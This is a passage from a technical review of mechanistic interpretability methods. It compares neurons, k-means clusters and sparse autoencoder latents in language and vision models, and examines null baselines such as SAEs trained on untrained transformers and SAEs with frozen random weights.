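Paulo and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On each token, they treated all but the 32 or 256 most active neurons as inactive. The table gives median scores. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
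| Gemma neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma SAE latents (131,000) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama neurons, top 256 per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama neurons, top 32 per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama SAE latents (262,000) | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Llama's neurons did no better than the random SAE. That comparison is rough, because Paulo and colleagues designed the random SAE to match the Gemma SAEs. The large gap between neurons and latents within each model is more reliable. Sparsity can't explain most of the gap, since fewer than 60 latents are active on a token, comparable to the 32 neurons kept. Keeping fewer neurons helped a little.

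One description per neuron may be a poor fit for Llama and Gemma. A GPT-2 neuron's activation depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs, but Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities, each based on its own weighted sum. Each sum can be positive or negative, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four combinations of signs can have quite different functions. A positive activation can arise when both sums are positive or when both are negative, so a list of the highest activations doesn't show everything the neuron does. Describing each combination separately might raise the neurons' scores.

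Better explainers might help too. In 2024, researchers had a language model propose descriptions for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and used automated scores to pick the best ones. Picking the best of several descriptions raises the score of any unit, including a random direction, so these scores need to be compared with those of random directions whose descriptions were picked the same way.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and latents without using descriptions. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They estimated how much each unit in Llama 3.1 8B affects the choice, kept the units with the largest effects, and set every other unit to its average activation. A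 circuit is faithful if the model then prefers the right verb about as strongly as before.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, which matched the results for SAE latents. Arora and colleagues got this result by using a more accurate method than earlier work for estimating each unit's effect, and by taking the neurons from inside the MLP. Previous circuit studies had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which goes straight into the residual stream. Switching to the neurons inside the MLP made circuits about 100 times smaller. This loosely resembles the rotation test in Network Dissection, where units also did better in the coordinates on which the nonlinearity acts.

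The result weakens some older comparisons between neurons and latents, including the main one in Pythia, which used coordinates of the residual stream, but the gap in explanation scores remains. Bricken and colleagues found a large difference in human ratings between latents and neurons inside the MLP, and latents also scored higher than MLP neurons in Pythia's early layers. Latents are therefore still easier than neurons to describe in a short phrase. This no longer implies that they are better units for tracing how a model produces its output, because a circuit of 200 neurons can be faithful even if none of its neurons has a description that would score well.

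## K-means centroids in vision and language models

Centroids fall between random directions and SAE latents because k-means fits them to the activations but does not assume that a network builds its activations from separate concepts. If clusters look as meaningful as latents, coherent top examples may only show that similar inputs have similar activations.

### A code with one active entry

The two steps of k-means, reassigning the activation vectors and recomputing the means, never increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids. The procedure therefore converges, though different starting points can lead to different clusters.

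With K centroids μ₁ to μ_K, replacing each vector with the nearest one gives a rough reconstruction, x ≈ f₁μ₁ + … + f_Kμ_K, where one f is 1 and all the others are 0. K-means is therefore a sparse code with exactly one active entry. Even the search for the nearest centroid resembles an SAE's encoder. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x·μ + ‖μ‖²

The centroid μ nearest to an activation x is the one with the largest x·μ − ‖μ‖²/2, since ‖x‖² is the same for every centroid. This is a weighted sum of x's coordinates plus a bias, as in an SAE, except that k-means uses only the largest result. An SAE with a single active latent is slightly more flexible, because it can also scale the direction. An ordinary SAE with 4,096 latents is far more flexible, because it can combine dozens of them in any amounts, whereas k-means with 4,096 clusters has only 4,096 possible reconstructions.

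### Reading a cluster by its members or by projection

A researcher can interpret a cluster by listing its members, starting with those closest to the centroid, or by treating the centroid as a direction and ranking all inputs by their projection onto it. The two methods can give different labels. For example, if recipes form a cluster centred at (2, 1) and legal notices form one centred at (6, 2), the recipe centroid projects to 2.2 along its own direction and the legal notice centroid projects to 6.3. The top examples by projection for the recipe cluster would then be legal notices, even though all its members are recipes.

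The two rankings agree if all activation vectors have the same length, because ‖x‖² in the equation above is then the same for every input. Researchers therefore often subtract the average activation and rescale each vector to length one before clustering.

### Clusters and neurons in an image classifier

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compared centroids with neurons in an early, 256-neuron layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. It measured similarity with LPIPS, a program that compares how two images activate a standard image classifier.

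To validate the similarity measure, LPIPS, the researchers gave it the image-choice test from Zimmermann and colleagues' study and compared its choices with the participants'. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50, which is well above chance (0.5), but LPIPS and the participants still disagreed often. The AUC was lower in later layers, so the researchers restricted the rest of their analysis to an early layer. The check also tested LPIPS rather than the index itself, and it used networks trained on different images.

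K-means directions scored higher than neurons, PCA directions, ICA directions and directions from non-negative matrix factorisation. They also scored higher than an early type of SAE, with a mean of −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. The units of the index are arbitrary, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made no difference.

The researchers also ran the image-choice test in software with less extreme images, measuring similarity by average colour, LPIPS or class label. Clusters did better than neurons at every level of difficulty, so their advantage isn't limited to the top five images. The advantage was largest for colour and smallest for class labels.

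### Similar activations and similar images

This comparison is partly circular. The index gives higher scores to units whose top images look alike, and k-means forms its units by grouping inputs with similar activations. In an early layer, which responds mostly to colours and textures, images with similar activations usually look alike. LPIPS adds to the circularity because it also measures how close two images are in an image classifier's activations.

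Centroids also have a geometric advantage. If two activation vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a centroid, their similarity to each other is at least 0.62, and about 0.81 if they have nothing else in common. A high activation on a neuron constrains only one of the 256 coordinates, so two of its top images can differ greatly in the other 255. A neuron could therefore detect a property such as a diagonal edge perfectly and still score badly because its top images differ in colour and content.

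A simple null would be to score a random image together with its four nearest neighbours in activation space. If such groups scored as high as centroids, the index would be measuring only closeness. Klindt and colleagues didn't report this comparison, but they did score points on the line between two centroids and found that the index dropped sharply between them. A point between two groups of images has nearest neighbours in both, so the drop suggests that the clusters aren't arbitrary divisions of evenly spread activations, though it doesn't show that the network uses them.

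Klindt and colleagues also repeated the test on an untrained network. Clusters already had an advantage over neurons there, so the advantage must not come from training. Training did change what the images in a cluster have in common. Colour was the best predictor before training, and class labels became more predictive afterwards. Clusters also did better than single recording sites in the visual cortex of macaques. The advantage seems to come largely from grouping similar responses, whatever system produced them.

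### How much variance clusters explain

The figure of 72–87% of variance, mentioned above in connection with BERT's geometry, comes from an informal weekend experiment in 2025 on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. It tested whether SAEs reconstruct activations well only because the activations form clusters. Explained variance is

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and x̄ is the average activation. To match the SAEs, the experiment used about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters.

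The first version reported that clusters explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. Another researcher got only 60% on Pythia, or 72% with the original code's formula. The experiment had used different definitions of explained variance for the clusters and the SAEs. With the same definition for both, clusters explained 72–87%, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones, which often exceed 90%. A quick replication on GPT-2 gave similar results, with about 87% for 3,072 clusters and 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

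Whether 72–87% is high depends on what k-means would achieve on data without clusters. A tentative run on random data gave 70–85%, but from code that nobody had checked. For a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, that result is impossible. Information theory limits the share of variance that K centroids can explain on new data to

1 − K^(−2/d)

With 16,384 centroids and Pythia's 512 dimensions, the limit on explained variance is 3.7%. Reaching 72% would require data that varies equally in about 15 dimensions or fewer. Either the random data varied mostly in a few dimensions, or the code contained an error. Real activations also tend to vary mostly in a few dimensions, so k-means could explain most of their variance even if they formed no clusters. A fair null would be random data with the same covariance as the activations.

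Explained variance is also a poor sign of what a network has learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about the same share of variance in an untrained Pythia-70M as in the trained one.

One objection to the Pythia result was that larger models may not cluster as well. Small models mostly represent individual tokens, which a single cluster can capture, but an activation in a larger model may belong to several groups at once. Two later studies give some evidence on this. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) used a relative of k-means that builds each region around a real activation instead of a mean. An activation joins the nearest region if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, 203 regions explained up to 53% of the variance.

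Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error of k-means with 32,000 clusters and of published SAEs.

| Model and layer | K-means error | SAE error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 1.104 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 5.966 | 4.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.066 | 0.038 |

In three of the four layers, the error of k-means was 1.3 to 1.9 times that of the SAE. In Llama's layer 8, k-means had the lower error, which is probably due more to that SAE than to clustering. Clusters thus still capture a good deal in models of this size. But raw errors can't be compared with Pythia's percentages, so it is unclear whether clustering gets worse as models grow.

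### An automated rating of plain clusters

In a quick look at the clusters from the Pythia experiment, the top examples seemed to share related words or contexts, much like those of SAE latents. The experiment included no count of how many clusters had a theme and no blind rating.

The LessWrong post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* does report an automated rating. Its author sorted activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The test works as follows:

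1. Take the 20 distinct text snippets closest to one cluster's centroid, with the relevant token marked.
2. Build a decoy set with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters.
3. Show both sets to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask which one came from a single cluster.

Over 500 trials for each number of clusters, the judge was right about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048. For the latents of an SAE with 65,536 entries, it was right about 79% of the time. Assuming the judge guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the real set, it recognised about 94% of the clusters and 58% of the latents.

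The comparison is unfair to the SAE, as the author acknowledges. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the top 20 were the closest 0.01%. Each latent had only about 39 candidates, so its top 20 included half of all the snippets that activated it, many of them weakly. As the football example showed, examples look more consistent when a reader sees a smaller fraction of them. Comparing the closest 0.01% of a cluster with the strongest 0.01% of a latent's activations would require far more text for the SAE.

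The post also has no null baseline, so its 97% pass rate for plain centroids can't be compared with the rate for random directions. As in the intruder task, random directions could score far above chance, because their top snippets might well come from one or two groups of similar text.

Rumbelow tested regions on 500 concepts chosen in advance. For each concept, she picked the region that best separated 72 texts containing the concept from 72 without it, then tested that region on new texts. Scoring texts by their similarity to the region's mean gave an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE latents selected in the same way. Using the real activation that anchored each region instead of its mean gave 0.832, so the mean summarized a region better, even though it may not match any activation the model produces.

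Testing on new texts rules out labels that fit only a handful of top examples. But a classifier that counts words scored 0.931 on the same benchmark, so detecting these concepts takes little more than recognising vocabulary. Selecting the best of 5,796 regions also gives some advantage to any large collection of units, which could be measured by applying the same selection rule to 5,796 random directions.

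### Regions that start from k-means

A centroid ignores all differences between the members of its cluster. The method that Shafran and colleagues used to divide the activation spaces of Gemma and Llama keeps some of them. It is called a mixture of factor analysers, and it describes an activation in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the region's centre, W_k contains ten directions along which its members vary, and z gives the position along each. The researchers ran k-means on 4 million activations to get starting centres. They then adjusted the centres and directions together to make 100 million activations as probable as possible under the model. The final centres are therefore no longer plain k-means centroids.

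To compare the method with SAEs, they broke up 50 activations with each and asked what share of the result was interpretable:

share = total length of the interpretable parts / total length of all parts

The share counted as interpretable was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs, but the two methods had to meet different criteria. An SAE latent counted if a language model judged that its Neuronpedia description related to the text at hand. For the mixtures, the description of a region's centre was based on typical texts from that region, so an activation assigned to the region will usually fit it. For the offset from the centre, annotators checked whether the activation and its ten nearest neighbours shared a concept that was weak or absent in the region's farthest members. As with the CIFAR-10 index, nearby activations are likely to pass such a test.

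The formula also favours methods that use few parts. Suppose an SAE describes an activation with one well-labelled latent of length 10 and 30 unrelated latents of length 1. The interpretable share is 10 / 40, or 25%. If the 30 small latents are at right angles to each other, their sum has a length of only about 5.5, so they matter much less than their 75% share suggests. A mixture has only two parts, a centre and an offset, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.29 is weak evidence that regions are more meaningful than latents. Shafran and colleagues included plain k-means only in the reconstruction test, so their figures don't include a rating for ordinary centroids.

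### What coherent clusters imply about computation

A coherent cluster shows that the network gives similar activations to inputs that people also consider similar. Later layers receive similar vectors for these inputs, so knowing an input's cluster will often help predict the network's output. But the network need not represent the cluster as a separate thing.

Rumbelow illustrates this with colour words. Suppose a network stores colour, language and grammatical role separately, and colour affects the activation most and grammatical role least. With 10 colours, 5 languages and 4 roles, it needs at most 19 directions, one for each value. A coarse clustering would find 10 clusters, one per colour. A finer one would split each colour by language, and a still finer one would find all 200 combinations. Every cluster would be coherent, but none would stand for "French" or "adjective" alone. We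 should therefore expect coherent clusters whether a network works with regions or, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, adds up separate concepts.

Clusters and SAE latents also divide the same activations differently. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest on each region's direction with the top tokens of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. Only about one in five of the 203 regions closely matched a latent. Both sets of units can look meaningful, so readers can't tell from appearance alone which set the network uses.

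Changing activations gives more direct evidence. In one of two examples in *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, the author took a prompt ending in "import java" and moved the last token's activation to the centroid of a cluster for "org" in Java package names. The model then continued with "org" packages instead of "java" ones, so the centroid carries information that later layers can use. But because the change replaced the activation's entire direction, the example doesn't show which part of the centroid mattered. A real activation from the same cluster might also have had the same effect.

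Shafran and colleagues tested more selective changes on two tasks, using small mixtures trained on the tasks' own prompts. In the first, they tried to change a single fact that Gemma associates with a place, such as its continent, without affecting others. The centres of regions alone worked about as well as the full mixture, with 86% accuracy for continents. In the second, they tried to change which position in a multiple-choice list the model treats as the correct answer. The full mixture reached 80%, but the centres alone only 39%. Much of the information about the answer's position lies in differences within regions, which k-means discards.

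## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

K-means clusters looked more interpretable than neurons even in an untrained image network, so units can look meaningful without any learning. In a study first posted in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and later revised and retitled, Heap and colleagues tested this for SAEs by training them on the activations of untrained transformers and scoring the latents as usual. These latents scored about as well as latents from trained transformers.

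### Five versions of each model

The study covers Pythia models in five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and five versions of each size:

- the trained model
- the model at step 0, with the weights it had before any training
- a fully re-randomised model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces each trained weight matrix
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the corresponding weights at the output
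- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding

In the noise control, the word "dog" enters the model as a different vector every time it occurs. The activations therefore contain no information about which words are in the text, and descriptions of the latents should score at chance. In the three untrained versions, "dog" always enters as the same vector, even in versions where that vector is random.

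Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest, and 32 latents were active on each token. They trained SAEs on every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then drew 100 random latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and score the descriptions by fuzzing and detection.

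### Similar scores with and without training

At every size, the trained model and the three untrained versions scored similarly on both tests, while the noise control did much worse. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Scores fell with depth in the models up to 410 million parameters but not in the 1-billion model. In the largest model, the trained version got worse in the later layers.

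Heap and colleagues published most of these results as curves, but for the largest model they also gave the scores of two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers. The table gives mean fuzzing scores (AUROC, where chance is 0.5), each from only eight latents.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.85 | 0.88 |
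| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

In the later layers, the untrained versions have higher averages than the trained ones. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but it provides no evidence that training makes latents easier to describe.

Weak SAE training doesn't seem to explain the similarity, because the pattern was much the same when the researchers trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text. Changing the number of latents in the Pythia-160M SAEs also made little difference. For Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many latents as activation coordinates, and four latents active per token, reconstructed the activations clearly worse but got similar scores. The test therefore failed to distinguish good SAEs from poor ones, just as it failed to distinguish trained models from untrained ones. Severely undertrained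 SAEs, trained on a million tokens, did score much lower in deep layers.

Some high-scoring descriptions look wrong. In the five published examples for one latent of the fully re-randomised model, the active token is always "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". Llama described the latent as "polite expressions of gratitude", and the description scored 0.946. Another latent responds to the name Ethel in its published examples, but its description, which scored 0.937, concerns organisations and places where people gather. In these cases, the scorer probably used some clue other than the descriptions.

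Standard measures of SAE quality, such as explained variance, were also broadly similar for the trained and untrained models. The re-randomised models scored closer to the trained model than the step 0 model did, possibly because their weights have the same scale as the trained ones. One common measure, how well the model still predicts text from the reconstructed activations, is useless here because an untrained model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

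### How random weights preserve tokens

The high scores make sense if the latents detect individual tokens. Each position in a text holds only one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, so a direction for one particular token is rarely active, and SAEs are trained to find such directions.

Random embeddings are enough to provide directions that single out one token. The cosine similarity between two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In the largest Pythia model, where d is 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016, and the closest of 50,000 other tokens would have a similarity of only about 0.07 to a given token's embedding. In the smallest model, where d is 512, the closest would have a similarity of about 0.19. A latent that points along the embedding of "vegetables", with a threshold at half that embedding's projection,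 would therefore respond only to "vegetables".

The embedding also remains present in later layers, because a transformer adds each layer's output to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. Random layers mix in some information from earlier tokens, but the current token's contribution stays largely the same each time that token occurs. The noise control removes this consistency, and its scores drop to chance.

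### A toy model of random layers

Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for the sparse structure in untrained networks. Random layers may preserve structure already in the input, or they may create some of it. The researchers used artificial data to test whether either could happen.

For a single linear layer, preservation follows from the algebra. Suppose z lists the strengths of many concepts, most of them close to zero, and a matrix D compresses z into a shorter vector:

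x = Dz + noise

A layer with weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The result has the same form as before, with WD in place of D. The concepts are still sparse and still overlap, but along different directions. This holds for any W, random or trained, although a W that reduces the number of dimensions could make some concepts impossible to tell apart.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so the researchers sent data through a random two-layer MLP. In a small example with three concepts in two dimensions, the points formed one arm for each concept. After the MLP, fewer points lay between the arms, so the structure looked cleaner.

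A larger experiment had 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs recovered the original concept directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was well chosen. The researchers then trained SAEs on data from before and after the random MLP, and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They measured how much variance each SAE explained at a given level of sparsity.

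Before the MLP, an SAE could represent the concept data much more sparsely than the noise. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller, so the random MLP had produced fairly sparse outputs even from noise. The results were similar for GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. These vectors began closer to Gaussian noise than the concept data did, and a random MLP made both the vectors and the noise easier to represent sparsely.

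Both explanations are possible, and Heap and colleagues left open which matters more in transformers. But sparseness alone can't produce a high interpretability score. If a random layer creates sparse structure from noise, no description of the text could predict that structure, because it has nothing to do with the text. High scores require activations that depend consistently on the input, and token identity is the simplest thing they could depend on.

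### Measuring how many tokens a latent covers

To check whether the latents of untrained models are mostly token detectors, Heap and colleagues took each latent's max-activating examples and added up its activation on each distinct token. If p_t is the share of the total that falls on token t, the latent's token entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. The next table gives average entropies for the same published latents. All the individual values are below 0.75, so the researchers probably rescaled them, and only comparisons between them are informative.

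| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy separates trained from untrained models in the later layers, where fuzzing scores do not. In the full results, entropy rises with depth in the trained model but stays low in the untrained ones. In the last layer sampled from the re-randomised model with trained embeddings, one latent responds only to the ampersand and has a perfect fuzzing score of 1.000. A latent in layer 20 of the trained model, with an entropy of 0.639 and a fuzzing score of 0.900, responds to parts of names such as Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. These tokens have little in common in spelling, so the latent apparently depends on something the model has learned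 about them.

Latents in the noise control also have high entropy, but their activation is spread over many tokens for no describable reason. A latent is therefore more informative about learning if it has both high entropy and a good description. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against fuzzing score for the largest model and found many such latents only in the trained version. In the untrained versions, scores tended to fall as entropy rose, which suggests that descriptions worked mainly for latents tied to a few tokens. Of the 16 published latents from the trained model, four have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8. None of the 48 from the untrained versions has an entropy above 0.4.

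Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. A latent that responds to the word "die" in German but not in English would have an entropy of 0, even though its response depends on context. A latent that responds to ten unrelated words would have a high entropy without representing anything abstract.

### An earlier test with shuffled weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer transformer with a version whose weights were shuffled, and concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. This conclusion seems to conflict with the later study, but their automated scores are consistent with that study's results. When they had Claude 2 predict the latents' activations from descriptions, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one.

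The average was misleading because the shuffled model had two kinds of latent. Bricken and colleagues called a latent "single-token" if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled model had more of these than the trained model, and they were purer, often responding to the same token even at their weakest activations, which makes them very easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which did about as well as polysemantic neurons.

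Human raters scored the trained model higher, partly because the rubric also covered the tokens that a latent makes more likely to come next. Random output weights have no sensible relation to a latent's theme, so the shuffled latents got no points for this and could score at most 11 out of 14, however well their descriptions fitted the activating text.

Bricken and colleagues also tested these output effects automatically, by giving Claude a latent's description and having it predict whether particular tokens were likely to follow. Half of the tokens were ones the latent promotes and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

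| Units | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Latents of the trained model | 74% |
| Neurons of the trained model | 53% |
| Latents of the shuffled model | 50% |

This test can distinguish the models because SAE training uses only the activations, not the weights after them. If a description derived mainly from activating text also predicts a latent's effect on the output, the model must have learned some connection between that text and the effect. Researchers can read the effect directly from the output weights in a one-layer transformer, but in a deeper model they would have to change the latent's activation and measure how the output changes.

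### Board positions as known concepts

Another way to make the test harder is to look for properties that no single token reveals. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, using small transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. A transcript lists the moves but not the board positions, so a model has to track the game to represent the board. For example, "Nf3" means that a knight has moved to f3, but whether it is still there ten moves later depends on the moves in between.

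The researchers used software to label each position with properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties of this kind, one for each square and type of piece. They also used strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They turned each latent into a yes-or-no detector by choosing a cutoff t, and measured coverage:

coverage = average over properties g of the highest F1 score that any latent reaches on g

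A second measure, board reconstruction, tested whether the latents together could reproduce the position. The researchers used 1,000 games to find latents that were right at least 95% of the time when they indicated a property, then used those latents to predict positions in 1,000 other games.

SAEs trained on a randomly initialised chess model did much worse on these measures than SAEs trained on the real one. This is consistent with the Pythia results, because the board measures count only latents that track the game, whereas a description-based test would also count latents that respond only to surface features such as particular tokens. Even the trained chess model had many latents of that kind.

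The null is still necessary, because chance alone produces coverage above zero. If a pawn stands on h2 in 60% of positions, a latent that is always active detects it with a precision of 60% and a sensitivity of 100%, for an F1 score of 0.75. Choosing the best of thousands of latents raises the chance level further. The measures also depend on the researchers' list of properties, so they miss any concept the model uses that isn't on the list.

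### Concept labels for images

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used known concepts to test interpretability measures. They studied SAEs for CLIP, a vision model, and scored them on two sets of labelled photographs. CUB has photographs of birds labelled with features such as a striped belly or a spotted breast, and COCO has everyday scenes with labelled objects. They compared the trained SAEs with an SAE that kept its initial random weights and with purely random activations.

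Every case used a trained vision model, except those that used random activations instead. The untrained SAE is close to a set of random directions with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations, so it serves as a null baseline for training the SAE, not for training the vision model.

The researchers proposed two measures. MATCHScore finds up to three latents for each labelled concept and computes how well "at least one of them is active" predicts the label. TAPAScore then tests those latents on pairs of images that differ in one respect. For example, an image generator changes a bird's breast from plain to spotted and leaves everything else alone. The latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off:

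TAPAScore = average change for the added concept − average change for the removed one

Each change is +1 if the concept's latents switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. A set of latents that always responded correctly would score 1 − (−1) = 2. In the COCO pairs, the generator only removes objects, so the first term is zero and the best possible score is 1.

| Measure | Does it separate trained SAEs from both nulls? |
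|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Yes |
| TAPAScore | Yes, with scores near zero for both nulls |
| FMS, which uses a predictor to relate latents to concepts | On COCO but not on CUB |
| MS, the weighted similarity of the images that activate a latent | No |
| CKNNA, the preservation of neighbourhoods among activations | No, since the untrained SAE scores higher than trained ones |

MS, described earlier, averages over pairs of images in a large collection. Its failure fits the results for random directions, whose top images also tend to resemble each other. However, Klotz and colleagues averaged MS over all latents, which its designers didn't intend. The untrained SAE's high CKNNA score is also unsurprising, because random projections tend to preserve distances.

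An untrained SAE's MATCHScore rises with its number of latents, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. TAPAScore needs less correction because a chance match usually depends on something other than the concept. A random latent might match "spotted breast" because it responds to a species with spots, or to its usual background. The generator changes neither the species nor the background when it adds spots to another bird.

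### Whether token detectors count as interpretable

One reply to Heap and colleagues is that their results reveal no error. A latent that responds to "vegetables" in an untrained transformer is correctly described as doing so, and that description should score highly. On this view, the SAE accurately represents a model that does little more than pass its input along.

The reply is right about latents with accurate descriptions, but it doesn't cover inaccurate ones, such as "polite expressions of gratitude" for a latent that responds to "cou". Making it also means accepting the main point, that a high average score can't show whether a model has learned anything. Researchers usually train SAEs to find out what a model has learned.

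A token detector in a trained model may still combine several features the model learned. Bricken and colleagues found a latent in a small SAE that responded to every word beginning with the token "P". Larger SAEs for the same model split it into many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with a different effect on the output. Low entropy in a trained model can therefore mean that the SAE is too small to show the distinctions the model makes.

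Finding the same latents in two separately trained models also doesn't show that training produced them. Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and matched each latent in one with the most similar latent in the other. The median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But latents from two untrained transformers would probably also be closely correlated, since "vegetables" detectors in both would be active on the same tokens. The 0.72 would need to be compared with the median correlation for pairs of untrained models.

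According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probing, feature attribution and even causal analyses can, like SAEs, produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative account of the computation. For an SAE latent, an obvious alternative is a lookup table that predicts the latent's activation from the current token alone, using the latent's average activation on that token in other text. If the table predicts the activation as well as the latent's description does, the description's accuracy is no evidence that the model has combined the token with its context.

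## Sparse autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on untrained language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and fixed some of the SAE's own weights at or near random values. If SAEs learn a model's concepts, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these restricted ones. Korznikov and colleagues reported that the restricted SAEs matched the ordinary ones on interpretability, probing and causal editing. How closely they match depends on the restriction, because some restrictions leave the SAE much more to learn than others.

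### Three restricted SAEs

Each latent has an encoder vector, whose weights determine when and how strongly the latent activates, and a decoder vector, the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. Ordinary training adjusts both. Korznikov and colleagues trained three nulls that restrict one or the other.

| Null | Encoder vectors | Decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random and fixed |
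| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Learned, but always within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random start |
| Frozen encoder | Random and fixed, with learned thresholds | Learned |

The soft-frozen decoder tests the researchers' suspicion that ordinary SAE training gets good results by slightly adjusting random directions, which they call lazy training. After 5% of its training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder vectors had barely moved.

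The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. The researchers repeated most of them on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 latents. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens. The designs included BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. In the main comparisons, about 160 latents were active on each token.

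To measure interpretability, the researchers drew 200 random latents from each SAE, leaving out those that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy then scored the description by detection, using it to judge whether each of 100 passages activated the latent. Fifty of the passages did, at varying strengths, and 50 did not. The score is the share of correct judgements, so chance is 0.5.

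### Each headline number and its null

The paper's abstract compares a null with a fully trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The three null scores don't all come from the same null. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
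| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did much worse than the soft-frozen decoder on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing, somewhat worse than the frozen decoder on probing, and averaged 0.88 on interpretability. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

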